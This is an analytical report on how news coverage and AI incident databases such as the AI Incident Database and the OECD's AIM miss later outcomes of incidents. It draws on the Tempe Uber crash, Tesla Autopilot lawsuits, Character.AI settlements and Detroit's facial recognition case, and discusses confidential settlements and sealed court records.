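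Time reported that incidents of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination had decreased in 2025, while reports of malicious actors using AI, particularly for scams and disinformation, had risen eightfold since 2022. A fake video of a politician could count as either misinformation or malicious use, so some of the change may come from how people and software label incidents. Algorithmic discrimination may have declined, or it may have become too familiar to report. Distinguishing a decline in discrimination from a decline in coverage requires a source that does not depend on news interest, such as a count of complaints to a regulator.

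Readers can also mistake growing coverage for growing harm. Downs thought that conditions were usually far worse before the public noticed a problem than by the time it became interested, so coverage can grow while the harm is shrinking.

### The death in Tempe, from crash to plea

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself with a safety driver behind the wheel. It was the first time a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian, and few AI incidents have received as much attention. The next day, the city's police chief said Uber was probably not at fault (Fortune, 2018). The chief had seen video from the car and thought Herzberg "came from the shadows right into the roadway".

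Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within eleven days of the crash. Woodall (2018), in *Uber reaches settlement with family of autonomous vehicle victim*, reported the family's lawyer as saying, without giving the terms, that the matter "has been resolved". The crash was still recent enough for a one-line statement to make news, whereas a settlement two years later might have passed unnoticed.

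Later that year the Tempe police released a 318-page report, which found that the crash was "entirely avoidable" and that the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had probably been streaming the television show *The Voice* on a phone. In March 2019 prosecutors from another county, Yavapai, found no basis for criminal liability for Uber. *Uber not criminally liable in fatal 2018 Arizona self-driving crash* (Shepardson and Somerville, 2019) reported that the prosecutors recommended that the Tempe police investigate Vasquez further. Insurance Journal's *No Criminal Liability for Uber in Fatal 2018 Arizona Self-Driving Car Crash* (2019) quoted their conclusion that the video "likely does not accurately depict the events that occurred". That conclusion removed much of the basis for the police chief's remark, which had been reported around the world a year earlier.

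The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, released more than 400 pages of documents in November 2019. Beene and Levin (2019), reporting for Bloomberg, led with the finding that Uber had not designed the software to expect people crossing outside a crosswalk. Two weeks later the board adopted its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

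The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system to leave emergency braking to the driver, who was looking down. The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture, the state's weak oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs as contributing factors. It made six recommendations, two of them to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator. NHTSA (2020) replied to those two in a letter of 6 March, but few people outside the field read this kind of follow-up.

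A grand jury in Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 27 August 2020. The prosecutor's office announced the charge on 15 September, according to an AP story carried by the Canadian radio station CKOM, so for almost three weeks even a thorough news search would not have found it. Almost three years later, on 28 July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge imposed three years of supervised probation. Newsday (2023), carrying another AP story, included her lawyers' account that she had been looking at a work messaging program while the show played on a second phone on the passenger seat.

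The AI Incident Database's *Incident 4* has 25 reports about the case. Their headlines and opening lines show which stage each one covers.

| Stage | When | Reports in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Crash and first reactions | March 2018 | 6 |
| Settlement with the family | March 2018 | 1 |
| Software fault, Uber's exit from Arizona, NTSB's preliminary findings | 2018 | 5 |
| Police report on the driver's phone | 2018 | 8 |
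| Prosecutors clear Uber and question the video | March 2019 | 0 |
| NTSB's documents and final report | November 2019 | 1 |
| Charge against the driver | September 2020 | 0 |
| Driver's guilty plea | July 2023 | 0 |
| Features and general articles | 2018 to 2022 | 4 |

Twenty-two of the 25 entries date from 2018. The police report produced more entries than the crash, probably because a driver watching television made an easy headline. None of the entries covers the charge, the plea or the prosecutors' doubts about the video. Someone who read only this record would read the police account of the phone eight times but would not learn that a court had convicted anyone.

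These counts measure what people submitted to the database, and the press covered the case more than the zeros suggest. The AP reported both the charge and the plea, and outlets as far away as Long Island and Saskatchewan ran its stories. Still, the record has only two entries from the almost three years between the charge and the plea: a 2021 trade article about who is liable when a self-driving truck crashes, and Wired's long 2022 feature on Vasquez. The case was open the whole time, so a quiet year or two may not mean that a case has ended. This famous death also had a federal investigation and a felony charge to bring reporters back, and most incidents have neither.

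### How to recognise this kind of silence

When coverage stops only because news interest has faded, the follow-up is in court files, regulators' documents or local outlets instead of the national news. The last few articles usually show where to look, because they name the bodies that still had something to decide. In the Tempe case these changed over time, from the city police to the Yavapai prosecutors, the NTSB and finally a court in Maricopa County, so a reader who followed only the police would have missed most of it.

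Local reports often include enough detail for readers to find a case in the court docket and follow it without waiting for another article. The Arizona Daily Independent's *Maricopa County Grand Jury Indicts Backup Driver In Fatal Self-Driving Uber Crash* (2020) is only a few sentences long, but it gives the court, the charge, the driver's plea of not guilty and the date of the next hearing, 27 October 2020.

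The vocabulary of a story changes as it ages, so finding later articles may take different search terms. In Lugos and Gruppi's data on attacks, words such as "victims" and "police" rose on the first day, while "legislation" and "suspect" were prominent by day 30. Articles about a prosecution may hardly mention the technology, so searching for the people, the charge and the court can find coverage that a search for "self-driving car crash" misses.

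For Chakan, this means looking for the five employees' case in the local courts, and for the accident in Marathi-language newspapers and the labour inspectorate's files. If a judgment turns up, the coverage stopped because interest faded.

The Tempe case may have had another development that few people noticed. Vasquez pleaded guilty to an "undesignated" felony, which could become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal. Late July 2026 marked three years since her plea. A change in the status of an old conviction is unlikely to make the news, so the place to check is the docket of the Maricopa County Superior Court.

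## How incident databases miss later developments

The AI Incident Database's record of the Tempe crash omits the charge against Rafaela Vasquez and her guilty plea because nobody submitted the articles about them. The OECD's AIM collects articles automatically, but it stops adding them to an incident after four days. A record in either database can stay the same for years while the court case continues.

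### AIM's four-day window

AIM has worked in its current form since November 2024, and the OECD is reprocessing older entries the same way. Event Registry detects clusters of articles, called events, and AIM retrieves only those with an AI tag, such as machine learning, self-driving cars or facial recognition. AIM can already miss a later development at this step. For example, an article about a negligence trial may name the defendants, the charge and the judge but mention the machine only once, and Event Registry may not tag it as an AI story.

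A small language model, GPT-4o mini, then reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem unrelated to any incident or hazard. A larger one, GPT-4o, checks the rest. The models also classify each article from its text, and the event takes the most common label among its articles. If no article describes an incident or hazard, AIM leaves the event out. Of about 1,000 events processed a day, the OECD's methodology page says in one place that about 10 remain and in another that about 30 do, so about 97% to 99% are removed. It is hard to predict whether the models would keep an article about a settlement, which describes no new harm.

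Another model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary from three articles by different outlets, favouring those that rank highly in their country. It does this when the event enters AIM, and the OECD doesn't describe any later rewriting. The summary therefore reflects what reporters knew in the first few days, when the police may still be guessing and the company has not finished its inquiry. A summary of the Tempe crash written that early might well have repeated the police chief's remark that Uber was probably not at fault.

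In the last step, grouping, AIM finds the ten existing entries whose summaries are most similar to the new one. It ranks them by cosine similarity, a standard measure of how close two texts are once software has turned them into lists of numbers. AIM then uses a model to determine whether the new event belongs with any of the ten. If it does not, AIM creates a new entry.

Each day, AIM adds articles to events that are one to four days old. The OECD chose this period to capture the peak of media coverage, but it may be a little short even for that purpose. In Lugos and Gruppi's data on disasters and attacks, coverage peaked on the fifth day.

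The OECD warns that articles appearing after the four days are likely to be misclassified as separate events. The grouping step could still match some of them to the original entry, since the OECD mentions no time limit on the comparison. But the model compares summaries, and a summary about lawyers and undisclosed terms may resemble other settlements more than an account of a robot falling on a welder. AIM has more than 17,000 entries, so the original may not be among the ten closest.

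Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that news outlets often publish articles about an incident months or years after it happened. They conclude that the four-day window probably splits single incidents across several entries. AIM can therefore contain too many entries, each with too little of the story. A reader who opens only the original entry will probably miss the outcome of a case, though a search of all of AIM may find it in a separate entry.

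### The AIID's open records

The AIID has no time limit, and a later recall, sanction or apology, like a lawsuit, normally belongs in the existing record. In an example from Atherton and McGregor, a local news report describes a robotaxi blocking an ambulance, and a regulator's later notice of an investigation goes into the same record. Editors should add a source if it contributes important facts, a primary document, a formal response or a substantially different perspective, so the Vasquez conviction would clearly qualify.

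Adding the source may not change the record's title or description, however. Atherton and McGregor advise editors to leave most later developments out of the description, and to revise it only if new information changes the essential event, the harm or AI's role. They don't want it to become "a rolling news digest". They also prefer titles that won't need replacing when someone sues. Editors can record a later development in a dated note, but they don't have to. Someone who reads only the title and description can therefore miss a verdict in one of the attached reports.

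Before any of this can happen, someone has to submit the source. Mengesha and colleagues count 5,866 submissions to the AIID, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors and the rest from an unknown number of anonymous ones. Most contributors work passively, submitting articles they happen to read, and some also use keyword alerts, searches and translation software. Passive reading is a reasonable way to find new incidents, because the first reports usually get the most coverage, but a poor way to find a settlement that gets two sentences in a local newspaper a year later.

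The editors could search for outcomes themselves, but their time is limited. When the database had just over 300 incidents, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, warned that handling every event manually would quickly overwhelm the editors. Spending 15 minutes a year looking for news about each of the roughly 1,800 incidents now in the database would take about 450 hours. Atherton and McGregor's priorities for auditing old records include duplicate entries, inconsistent names, weak dates and overconfident titles, but not missing outcomes. That is understandable for a small organisation, but it leaves editors with no set time to check what happened to people such as the five employees in Chakan.

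Sometimes the database lists the follow-up under a different incident number. Paeth and colleagues explain that reports and investigations often group similar accidents together without enough detail to tell them apart. Incident 711, for example, is about NHTSA opening a new investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. A reader looking at the record of one of those crashes could easily miss the investigation.

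Other incidents have no clear end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children went into foster care. Paeth and colleagues find it difficult to say when the harm to these families ended. No single verdict or report would complete the record of an incident like this.

### One invented incident in both databases

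Suppose a delivery robot knocks a woman down on a pavement and breaks her hip. Three outlets report it within two days, and a fourth interviews her family a week later. After 14 months, she and the robot's operator settle out of court, and a local newspaper mentions the settlement without giving the terms. After 30 months, a safety regulator publishes a report on its website that finds the operator knew the robot's obstacle sensor was faulty. A trade magazine covers the finding.

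| When | What becomes public | What happens in AIM | What happens in the AIID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 0 to 2 | Three articles about the injury | AIM creates an entry and a model writes the summary | A contributor submits one article and an editor creates a record |
| Day 9 | An interview with the family | The article comes too late for the entry and may start a second one | An editor adds it to the record if someone submits it |
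| Month 14 | A brief article about the settlement | If Event Registry tags it as AI news and the models keep it, it probably starts another entry | An editor adds it if someone submits it, probably without changing the description |
| Month 30 | The regulator's report and the magazine article | AIM takes only news, so the report cannot enter, but the article may start another entry | An editor can add both if someone submits them, and may revise the description to include the faulty sensor |

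In the worst case, neither database records anything after the second day. Both records then look the same as they would if the woman had recovered and nobody had paid her or investigated.

If every article gets through, AIM could have four unconnected entries for one broken hip. The entry about the settlement would probably be dated 14 months after the accident and could be mistaken for a new incident. The AIID would have a single record with the whole history in order, which is much more useful to someone who wants to know how the matter ended. But someone would have to notice and submit each development, including one that a local paper covered in two sentences.

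The finding at 30 months is the most important follow-up because it changes what people should believe about the cause. AIM's original summary would still describe a robot hitting a pedestrian for unknown reasons.

### How much follow-up the AIID records

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied what the AIID contains about the aftermath of incidents. They downloaded the database on 10 March 2025, when it had 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, with between 1 and 58 reports per incident. They classified all the incidents by who was harmed and whether the system's developer and deployer (the party that put it to use) were known. They then read all 638 reports on the 48 incidents in which editors had tagged at least one report as a "response". Finally, they compared common types of incident, such as Tesla crashes and deepfake scams, to see which drew responses.

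Editors of the AI Incident Database had started using the "response" tag in 2023. The database's *Defining an "AI Incident Response"* gives the tag's narrow meaning at that time as a public, official response from an entity allegedly responsible for developing or deploying the system. It typically explains what happened, why, and what the entity will do about it. Editors had tagged 163 reports, or 3.4% of the total. One incident had 28 of the tagged reports, and 25 incidents had one each.

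Only five of the tagged reports met the definition. Richards and colleagues give this as 5 out of 64 in their results and 5 out of 163 in their discussion. The correct denominator is almost certainly 163, because they also state that 97% of the tagged reports failed to meet the definition, and 5 is about 3% of 163 but about 8% of 64.

Three of the incidents with official responses were well known. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages. The robot maker Knightscope issued a "field incident report" after one of its security robots collided with a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. Google made a statement about Gemini's inaccurate images of historical people. The researchers found no sign that any developer or deployer had submitted a response to the database directly, as the editors had hoped. (Companies may have other reasons for not responding,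 which have nothing to do with how the database works.)

Some of the other 158 tagged reports quoted a company's reply to a journalist. The publisher of Sports Illustrated, for instance, blamed an outside supplier for articles that it had allegedly published under the names of authors invented by AI. Others covered the reactions of victims, parents and lawmakers. Incident 597, about fake nude images of students at a New Jersey high school, had 21 tagged reports, and coverage of the case followed a police investigation, the parents' campaign and a bill in Congress. All of this is follow-up, even though none of it is an official statement from whoever made the images.

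The figure of five therefore covers only official company statements, not all follow-up. The AIID has since adopted the broader definition in Atherton and McGregor's guide, which also covers actions by courts, regulators and harmed people. Many of the 158 reports might qualify under this definition, so a rise in responses after 2026 would not by itself show that companies had become more forthcoming.

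A missing tag is even weaker evidence, because the narrow definition excluded articles about lawsuits or settlements. The other 914 incidents had no tagged report but could have had such articles.

Richards and colleagues also found that some kinds of incident drew more tagged responses than others. The developer and deployer were both unknown in 9.4% of all incidents, but in 29% of those with a response. Most incidents of this kind involved deepfakes. The same organisation had developed and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in 33% of those with a response. The researchers suggest that people demand more action from society when there is nobody obvious to hold responsible. This is plausible, but the 29% represents only about 14 of 48 incidents, and a few heavily covered scandals account for many of the tagged reports.

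The researchers found only one response among incidents in which government bodies had used systems from known outside developers, although some of these incidents had led to wrongful arrests. It described how Detroit police were changing their use of facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. The researchers call the lack of debate about such cases worrying. There may have been little debate, or nobody may have submitted it to the database, and the database alone can't show which.

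One contributor told Richards and colleagues that they would stop looking for reports on an incident when new articles no longer added anything interesting or when time ran out. This rule avoids collecting near-duplicates, but articles usually start to repeat each other within days, long before a court or regulator has decided anything. A contributor who follows it therefore stops before the outcome and has no particular reason to come back. The researchers add that a single prolific person often submits many of the reports on an incident. When that person stops, the record may stop growing too, so the researchers did not treat the number of reports as a measure of media interest.

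### Studies that inherit the gaps

Research based on the databases can miss even more follow-up. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) classifies the responses to AI incidents using 9,705 entries from the AIID, AIM and the AIAAIC repository. For each entry, it uses only the first article that the database links to. This keeps famous incidents from dominating the results but excludes most responses that took months or years. The study is therefore a better guide to what organisations do straight after an incident than to how incidents end.

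*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged records from the same three databases into 9,001 incidents to compare them with what companies tell investors. Like the AIID, it counts later lawsuits and investigations as part of the original incident. But it groups records by similarity only if they are dated within 45 days of each other. In the invented example, AIM's separate entry for the settlement 14 months later would fall outside this limit, so it would probably remain a separate incident unless it shared an article link with another record of the accident.

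The researchers also instruct the language model that groups the records to keep them separate when in doubt, because a wrong match erases an incident, while a missed match only leaves a duplicate. This is a good rule for counting incidents, but it makes it harder to find out how they ended, since an outcome in a separate record is easy to miss.

Several proposals would help with part of the problem. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) develops a way to link newly submitted reports automatically to existing AIID incidents. This could save editors time, but it works only for reports that someone has submitted. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes a collection of AI agent failures. Its maintainers correct records in place and review the registry every week for new records, corrections and sources that have become unavailable. This review should catch a retracted article, but it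 would catch a court ruling only if someone looked for one.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) proposes that anyone reporting an incident to an official body should mark the report as initial, follow-up or final, and use a shared ID to connect reports of the same incident. This would do more than the other proposals to make silence informative, because a reader who found an initial report with no final report after three years would know that something was missing.

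### What silence in each database supports

After the first four days, a single AIM entry is unlikely to change whatever happens, so the lack of an update is almost no evidence about whether there were later developments. Searching all of AIM's entries for the people and companies involved gives better evidence, but only about developments that reached the news and that Event Registry tagged as being about AI.

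In the AIID, an empty record is stronger evidence that nothing happened when someone would probably have submitted any development. As an example with invented figures, a reader might start with even odds that an incident had a public outcome. If the incident is obscure and the chance that someone would submit its outcome is 20%, an empty record raises the probability that there was no outcome from 50% to about 56%. If the incident is famous and that chance is 70%, the probability rises to about 77%. The gaps in the Tempe record suggest that even 70% may be too high. Similar reasoning probably applies to the AIAAIC repository, which people also curate by hand.

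Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that "a lack of records is not evidence that a sector or country" is free of incidents. Their warning concerns incidents missing from the database, but it also applies to follow-up missing from an incident's record.

Readers can quickly check whether a database has missed a development. In AIM, they can search for the names of the people and companies involved and look for entries dated long after the event. In the AIID, the dates of the reports are more useful than their number. If all the reports come from the week of the accident, probably nobody has updated the record since. The editor's note may mention a later development, and the page for the company involved lists its other incidents, which might include a wider investigation. Atherton and McGregor recommend confirming anything important on the live site, because downloaded copies can be out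 of date.

A reader following up on the death in Chakan could search both databases for Automotive Stampings and Assemblies and the names of any accused employees, in case a later article about the prosecution has a separate entry. Finding none would be very weak evidence that no court had reached a verdict.

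## Settlements, non-disclosure agreements and sealed court records

In 2023 a Tesla using the company's Full Self-Driving software hit and killed Johna Story, 71, who had gotten out of her vehicle on an Arizona highway to direct traffic around an earlier crash. Story's daughter sued, and in mid-2026 the two sides settled without publishing the terms. Tesla's lawyer did not respond to questions, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026), but the daughter's lawyer confirmed the settlement by phone. Without that confirmation, the only public sign of the settlement would probably have been a dismissal in a court file.

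News outlets and databases miss many outcomes because their staff lack the time or interest to follow up. In a confidential settlement, the people who know the outcome have promised not to reveal some or all of it. How much they can hide depends on how far the claim has gone when they settle.

### From demand letter to dismissal

Suppose the woman whose hip the delivery robot broke, in the invented example above, hires a lawyer, who sends the robot's operator a demand letter describing the injury and asking for money. The letter and any reply are private. If the operator's insurer pays at this stage, the woman signs a release giving up her claim and often promises to keep the terms secret. Nobody has filed anything in court, so there is no docket to search. A reader might notice that a family has stopped talking to reporters, or that a lawyer who announced a lawsuit never filed one, but both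 can happen for other reasons.

Many US states require a judge to approve a settlement on behalf of a child, and some, including California, require it even if nobody has sued. In those cases, the request for approval creates a court record of a claim that would otherwise have none.

India has an exception that could matter for the death in Chakan. Under the Employees' Compensation Act of 1923, an employer has to deposit compensation for a fatal accident with a government commissioner instead of paying the family directly. If the state insurance scheme covered the welder, his family would have claimed from the scheme instead. Either way, a public office should have a record of the statutory payment, even if the family and the company never spoke about it. That record would not include any extra money the company paid privately.

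If the operator refuses to pay, the woman can sue. Her complaint is normally public and contains the names, the date and her version of events. Anyone can look up US federal cases on PACER, the courts' paid service, and many of the same documents are free on CourtListener, a non-profit archive. Access to state court files varies widely. Some claims never reach a court because the injured person accepted an arbitration clause in an app's terms of service. A private arbitrator decides those claims, usually without a public docket.

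Next comes discovery, in which each side has to give the other relevant evidence, such as internal emails, test logs and sworn testimony. This is where the woman's lawyer might learn that the operator knew about the faulty sensor. Under the federal rules, the parties don't file most of this material unless they use it in the case. The operator will probably also ask for a protective order, which limits who may see documents marked confidential and often requires the lawyers to return or destroy them afterwards. The Supreme Court upheld such limits in *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), reasoning that the exchange of evidence before trial has not traditionally been open to the public. The woman's lawyer could therefore know exactly why the robot hit her and be forbidden to tell the next victim. (Some companies avoid writing such things down at all, because, as McGregor (2026), in *Notes for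 the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, points out, plaintiffs may obtain the records.)

Some evidence becomes public when a party attaches it to a motion. A judge generally needs stronger reasons to seal a document that bears on a ruling than to keep confidential one that the parties only exchanged with each other. Sealing usually leaves a numbered entry on the docket, so readers can see that the document exists. Rulings are mostly public and remain so after a settlement.

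For example, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez died in California in February 2023 when his Tesla, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged, hit a parked fire truck at about 70 miles per hour. *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company reached a confidential settlement before a jury could hear the case. But Judge Vince Chhabria's ruling from May 2025 is still public. He dismissed a claim that Tesla had concealed information, allowed claims of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed, and found the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading". He was deciding only whether the claims could go forward, and no jury decided whether Tesla had misled the driver.

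When two private parties settle, they usually keep the agreement private. They file a notice of settlement or a stipulation of dismissal, which can be a single page saying that both sides agree to end the case. In federal court, a stipulation signed by all parties normally takes effect without a judge's approval. If the dismissal is "with prejudice", the plaintiff cannot bring the same claim again. Such a dismissal often indicates a settlement, but plaintiffs also drop cases without one.

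A social media case shows how hard it can be to tell a dropped lawsuit from a settled one. In July 2026, a US teenager dropped his lawsuit against Meta days before trial, according to The Straits Times' *US teenager drops suit against Meta in social media addiction case* (2026). His lawyers said he wanted to focus on recovery and avoid a long trial. YouTube, TikTok and Snap had already agreed to confidential settlements with him. Someone who read only the docket might well assume that all four companies had paid.

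Judges have to approve some settlements, including those in class actions. When Meta agreed to pay 29 states $17.1 billion over harm to young users, the judge questioned lawyers about the details at a hearing before approving the deal, as Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* describes. A settlement between a robot company and an adult with a broken hip would not normally require such a hearing.

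### How often claims settle and judges seal records

*What Is the Settlement Rate and Why Should We Care?* (Eisenberg and Lanvers, 2009) found that about 67% of lawsuits settled in the federal districts that include Philadelphia and Atlanta, compared with the figure of more than 90% that lawyers often give. The rate ranged from 27% for constitutional claims in the Atlanta district to 87% for tort claims, which include most injury claims, in the Philadelphia district.

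Someone injured by a robot will usually bring a tort claim, while someone wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match will usually bring a constitutional one. Going by these figures, if both lawsuits disappear from the news, the first is more likely to have settled. But the figures are two decades old and leave out claims settled before a lawsuit was filed, which nobody has reliably counted.

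Court-sealed settlement agreements are rare. Researchers at the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, examined 288,846 civil cases from 52 districts. *Sealed Settlement Agreements in Federal District Court* (Reagan and colleagues, 2004) reports 1,270 cases with sealed settlement agreements, or about one in 227. In 97% of these, the complaint was still open to the public.

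Secret settlements may be common even though sealed ones are rare, because a judge can seal only what the parties file, and most parties never file the agreement. In 97% of cases with a sealed settlement, a reader can still find out what the plaintiff alleged.

Medical malpractice settlements give a better idea of what private agreements contain. *Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Medical Malpractice Settlements by a Large Academic Health Care System* (Sage, Jablonski and Thomas, 2015) examined 124 settlements by the University of Texas system, 110 of which had a non-disclosure clause. All 110 clauses kept the terms and the amount secret, 56% also forbade the patient to reveal that there had been a settlement, 46% covered the facts of the claim, and 26% prohibited reporting to regulators.

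The agreements came from a single university system, and those with robot makers or chatbot companies may differ. Still, the study shows that "confidential settlements" can restrict very different things. Some of these patients could have told a reporter everything except the amount paid, while others could not even say that the dispute had been settled.

Judges seal evidence more often than they seal settlements, at least in large cases. In its 2019 series *Hidden Injustice*, Reuters examined 115 of the biggest groups of product-liability lawsuits that federal courts had combined over about 20 years. Judges had sealed evidence relevant to public health and safety in about half of them, usually without giving a reason. These groups mostly involved drugs, medical devices and other mass-market products with many victims, so the proportion may be much lower for a lawsuit over one robot.

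### What secrecy costs later victims

The economists Andrew Daughety and Jennifer Reinganum have modelled why a company and its first victim might both want secrecy that harms everyone else. Invented figures can illustrate the basic bargain, which comes from *Hush Money* (1999).

Suppose the woman's claim would cost the robot's operator $100,000 at trial, and the publicity would lead other people injured by its robots to bring claims costing it another $400,000. If she keeps quiet, only half of those claims are brought, which saves the operator $200,000. It would pay her up to $300,000 for a secret settlement, and she would accept anything above $100,000. If they settle at the midpoint, she receives $200,000, twice what her claim was worth. The operator pays $400,000 in total instead of $500,000, and the other victims receive $200,000 less in total.

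Secrecy also changes how much the operator would spend on safety. Suppose $450,000 worth of better sensors would have prevented all of these injuries. Buying them would have saved the operator money if the injuries were going to cost it $500,000, but not if they were going to cost it $400,000.

*Secrecy and Safety* (2005) adds customers who cannot observe how safe a product is. Average safety in that model is lower when a firm settles confidentially than when it is committed to openness. Customers understand this and buy less, so some firms would do better by promising openness if outsiders could check the promise cheaply enough.

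These results are theoretical, and how well they fit a real incident depends on whether publicity would have brought other victims forward. After the crash in Tempe, Uber's quick settlement with Elaine Herzberg's family could hide very little, because her death was already public knowledge. Secrecy probably does more damage when people can't easily tell that an AI system has harmed them. If a flawed screening program rejects someone's application for a flat, that person may not suspect the software until another applicant's case becomes public.

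Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act of 1990 voids any part of an agreement that conceals a "public hazard", such as a product that has caused injury and is likely to do so again. The two sides can still keep the amount secret. The law depends on somebody challenging the agreement, and an outsider who doesn't know what it conceals has little reason to try.

### Why people agree to keep quiet

Many injured people want confidentiality as much as the company does. A lawsuit over a teenager's suicide can put the child's private messages and psychiatric history in a public court file. If a settlement payment becomes public, it can attract scammers and requests for money from relatives. Story's daughter was "happy to put this behind her", her lawyer said.

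Settling is also quicker than waiting for a verdict and any appeals. The family of Walter Huang, whose case is described below, waited five years between filing their lawsuit and the eve of trial. A company may pay sooner, and perhaps pay more, if later claimants cannot use the amount as a starting point and if it does not have to admit fault. A complete ban on secrecy might lead companies to settle more claims before a lawsuit is filed, which would leave no complaint for the public to read.

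These are good reasons to conceal a victim's medical records or the size of a payment, but much weaker reasons to conceal how a machine failed. An agreement can keep the amount private while leaving both sides free to discuss the defect. This seems to be a real option, since about half of the non-disclosure clauses in the Texas agreements did not cover the facts of the claim.

### Three settlements compared

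Huang, a 38-year-old Apple engineer, died in March 2018 when his Tesla left a highway in Mountain View, California, with Autopilot engaged. It hit a barrier at about 71 miles per hour, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Settles Over Fatal Autopilot Crash on Eve of Trial* (2024). His family sued in 2019, claiming Tesla had exaggerated what its cars could do. Tesla settled the day before the trial was due to start in April 2024, the Associated Press (2024) reported. It seems to have been the company's first settlement of a case about its driver-assistance software, according to Axios' *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot crash lawsuit* (2024).

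Tesla also asked the court to seal the amount. Quartz's *Tesla has settled a lawsuit over an Apple engineer's fatal 2018 crash* reported the settlement alongside a 2022 statement by the company's chief executive, Elon Musk: "We will never surrender/settle an unjust case against us". Even with that statement, the settlement doesn't necessarily mean that Tesla thought the family was right. A company may settle a case it expects to win, because a trial is expensive and can put embarrassing evidence in the news.

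The main facts of the crash were already public before the settlement. The NTSB had published its findings in 2020, attributing the crash partly to Autopilot and partly to Huang, who was probably distracted by a game on his phone. The settlement kept the payment confidential and prevented a trial that would have examined Tesla's marketing in public.

The second case concerns Character.AI, where people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after forming a close relationship with one of them. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy) reports that a filing of 7 January 2026 showed that all the defendants had agreed to settle, and that court documents showed they had also settled four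 cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agreement was "in principle" and that the filings contained no details and no admission of liability.

The settlements still needed final terms and court approval, according to AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026), although news headlines made the cases sound finished. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) explains that the Florida court dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to complete the deal or show good cause to reopen it. That period ended in early April. If the docket shows no request to reopen the case, the deal probably held, but readers would have to check the docket themselves because news outlets don't usually report that a deadline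 passed without a filing.

About a week after the settlement, Character.AI and the law firm representing the families issued a joint statement praising the company's "innovative and decisive steps" on safety for teenagers. The families had accused the company in their lawsuits of lacking adequate safeguards. The company had since made changes, and had announced in late 2025 that it would ban open-ended chats for users under 18. These changes may have persuaded the lawyers, or the parties may have agreed on the wording as part of the settlement, so statements that parties make after settling are weaker evidence about safety than they seem.

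By contrast, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published Robert Williams's settlement with Detroit in June 2024. The city's police had arrested him at his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and daughters, after facial recognition software wrongly matched an old driving-licence photo of him to a shoplifter on a security video. They held him for about 30 hours. He sued in 2021 with the ACLU's help.

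Detroit paid $300,000 to settle the case. Its police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a facial recognition result, or on a witness picking the person from a photo line-up held directly after one. The city also agreed to train officers and to review the cases since 2017 in which police had used the technology to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court kept the power to enforce the agreement for four years.

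| | Huang v. Tesla | Garcia v. Character Technologies | Williams v. Detroit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Death in a 2018 crash | Suicide of a 14-year-old in 2024 | Wrongful arrest in 2020 |
| Settlement | April 2024, a day before trial | January 2026, at first only in principle | June 2024 |
| Payment | Secret | Secret | $300,000 |
| Changes required by the agreement | None made public | None made public | Limits on arrests, training and a review of old cases |
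| Where later information may appear | Court file | Court file, bankruptcy case | Court file, city records, results of the review |

The settlements over the two deaths were the more secretive ones, so secrecy doesn't show how serious an incident was. Who the parties were probably explains more. Williams and the ACLU wanted to change how police work, which is hard to do in private, and Detroit was spending public money, which gave it a duty to the public that Tesla and Character.AI didn't have.

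The Detroit agreement also makes later silence easier to interpret. Because the city promised a review, a reader can ask for the result, and a missing result would be a reason for concern. Huang's family and Tesla promised the public nothing, so years of silence since 2024 are to be expected.

### What a settlement leaves open

A settlement does not establish whether the AI system caused the harm. US federal evidence rules generally prevent people from using a settlement to prove or disprove the claim it resolved, partly because a party may pay simply to end the dispute. Even a large payment may reflect sympathetic victims and high legal costs as well as a strong case.

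Summaries of settlements can present allegations as established facts. OECD's *Tesla Settles Fatal Autopilot Crash Lawsuit in California* (2026) is an entry in AIM for the settlement over Mendoza's death. Its AI-generated summary presents Autopilot's failure to detect the fire truck as fact. That may be true, but the settlement did not establish it. The entry dates from September 2026, three and a half years after the crash, so a reader could also mistake it for a new incident.

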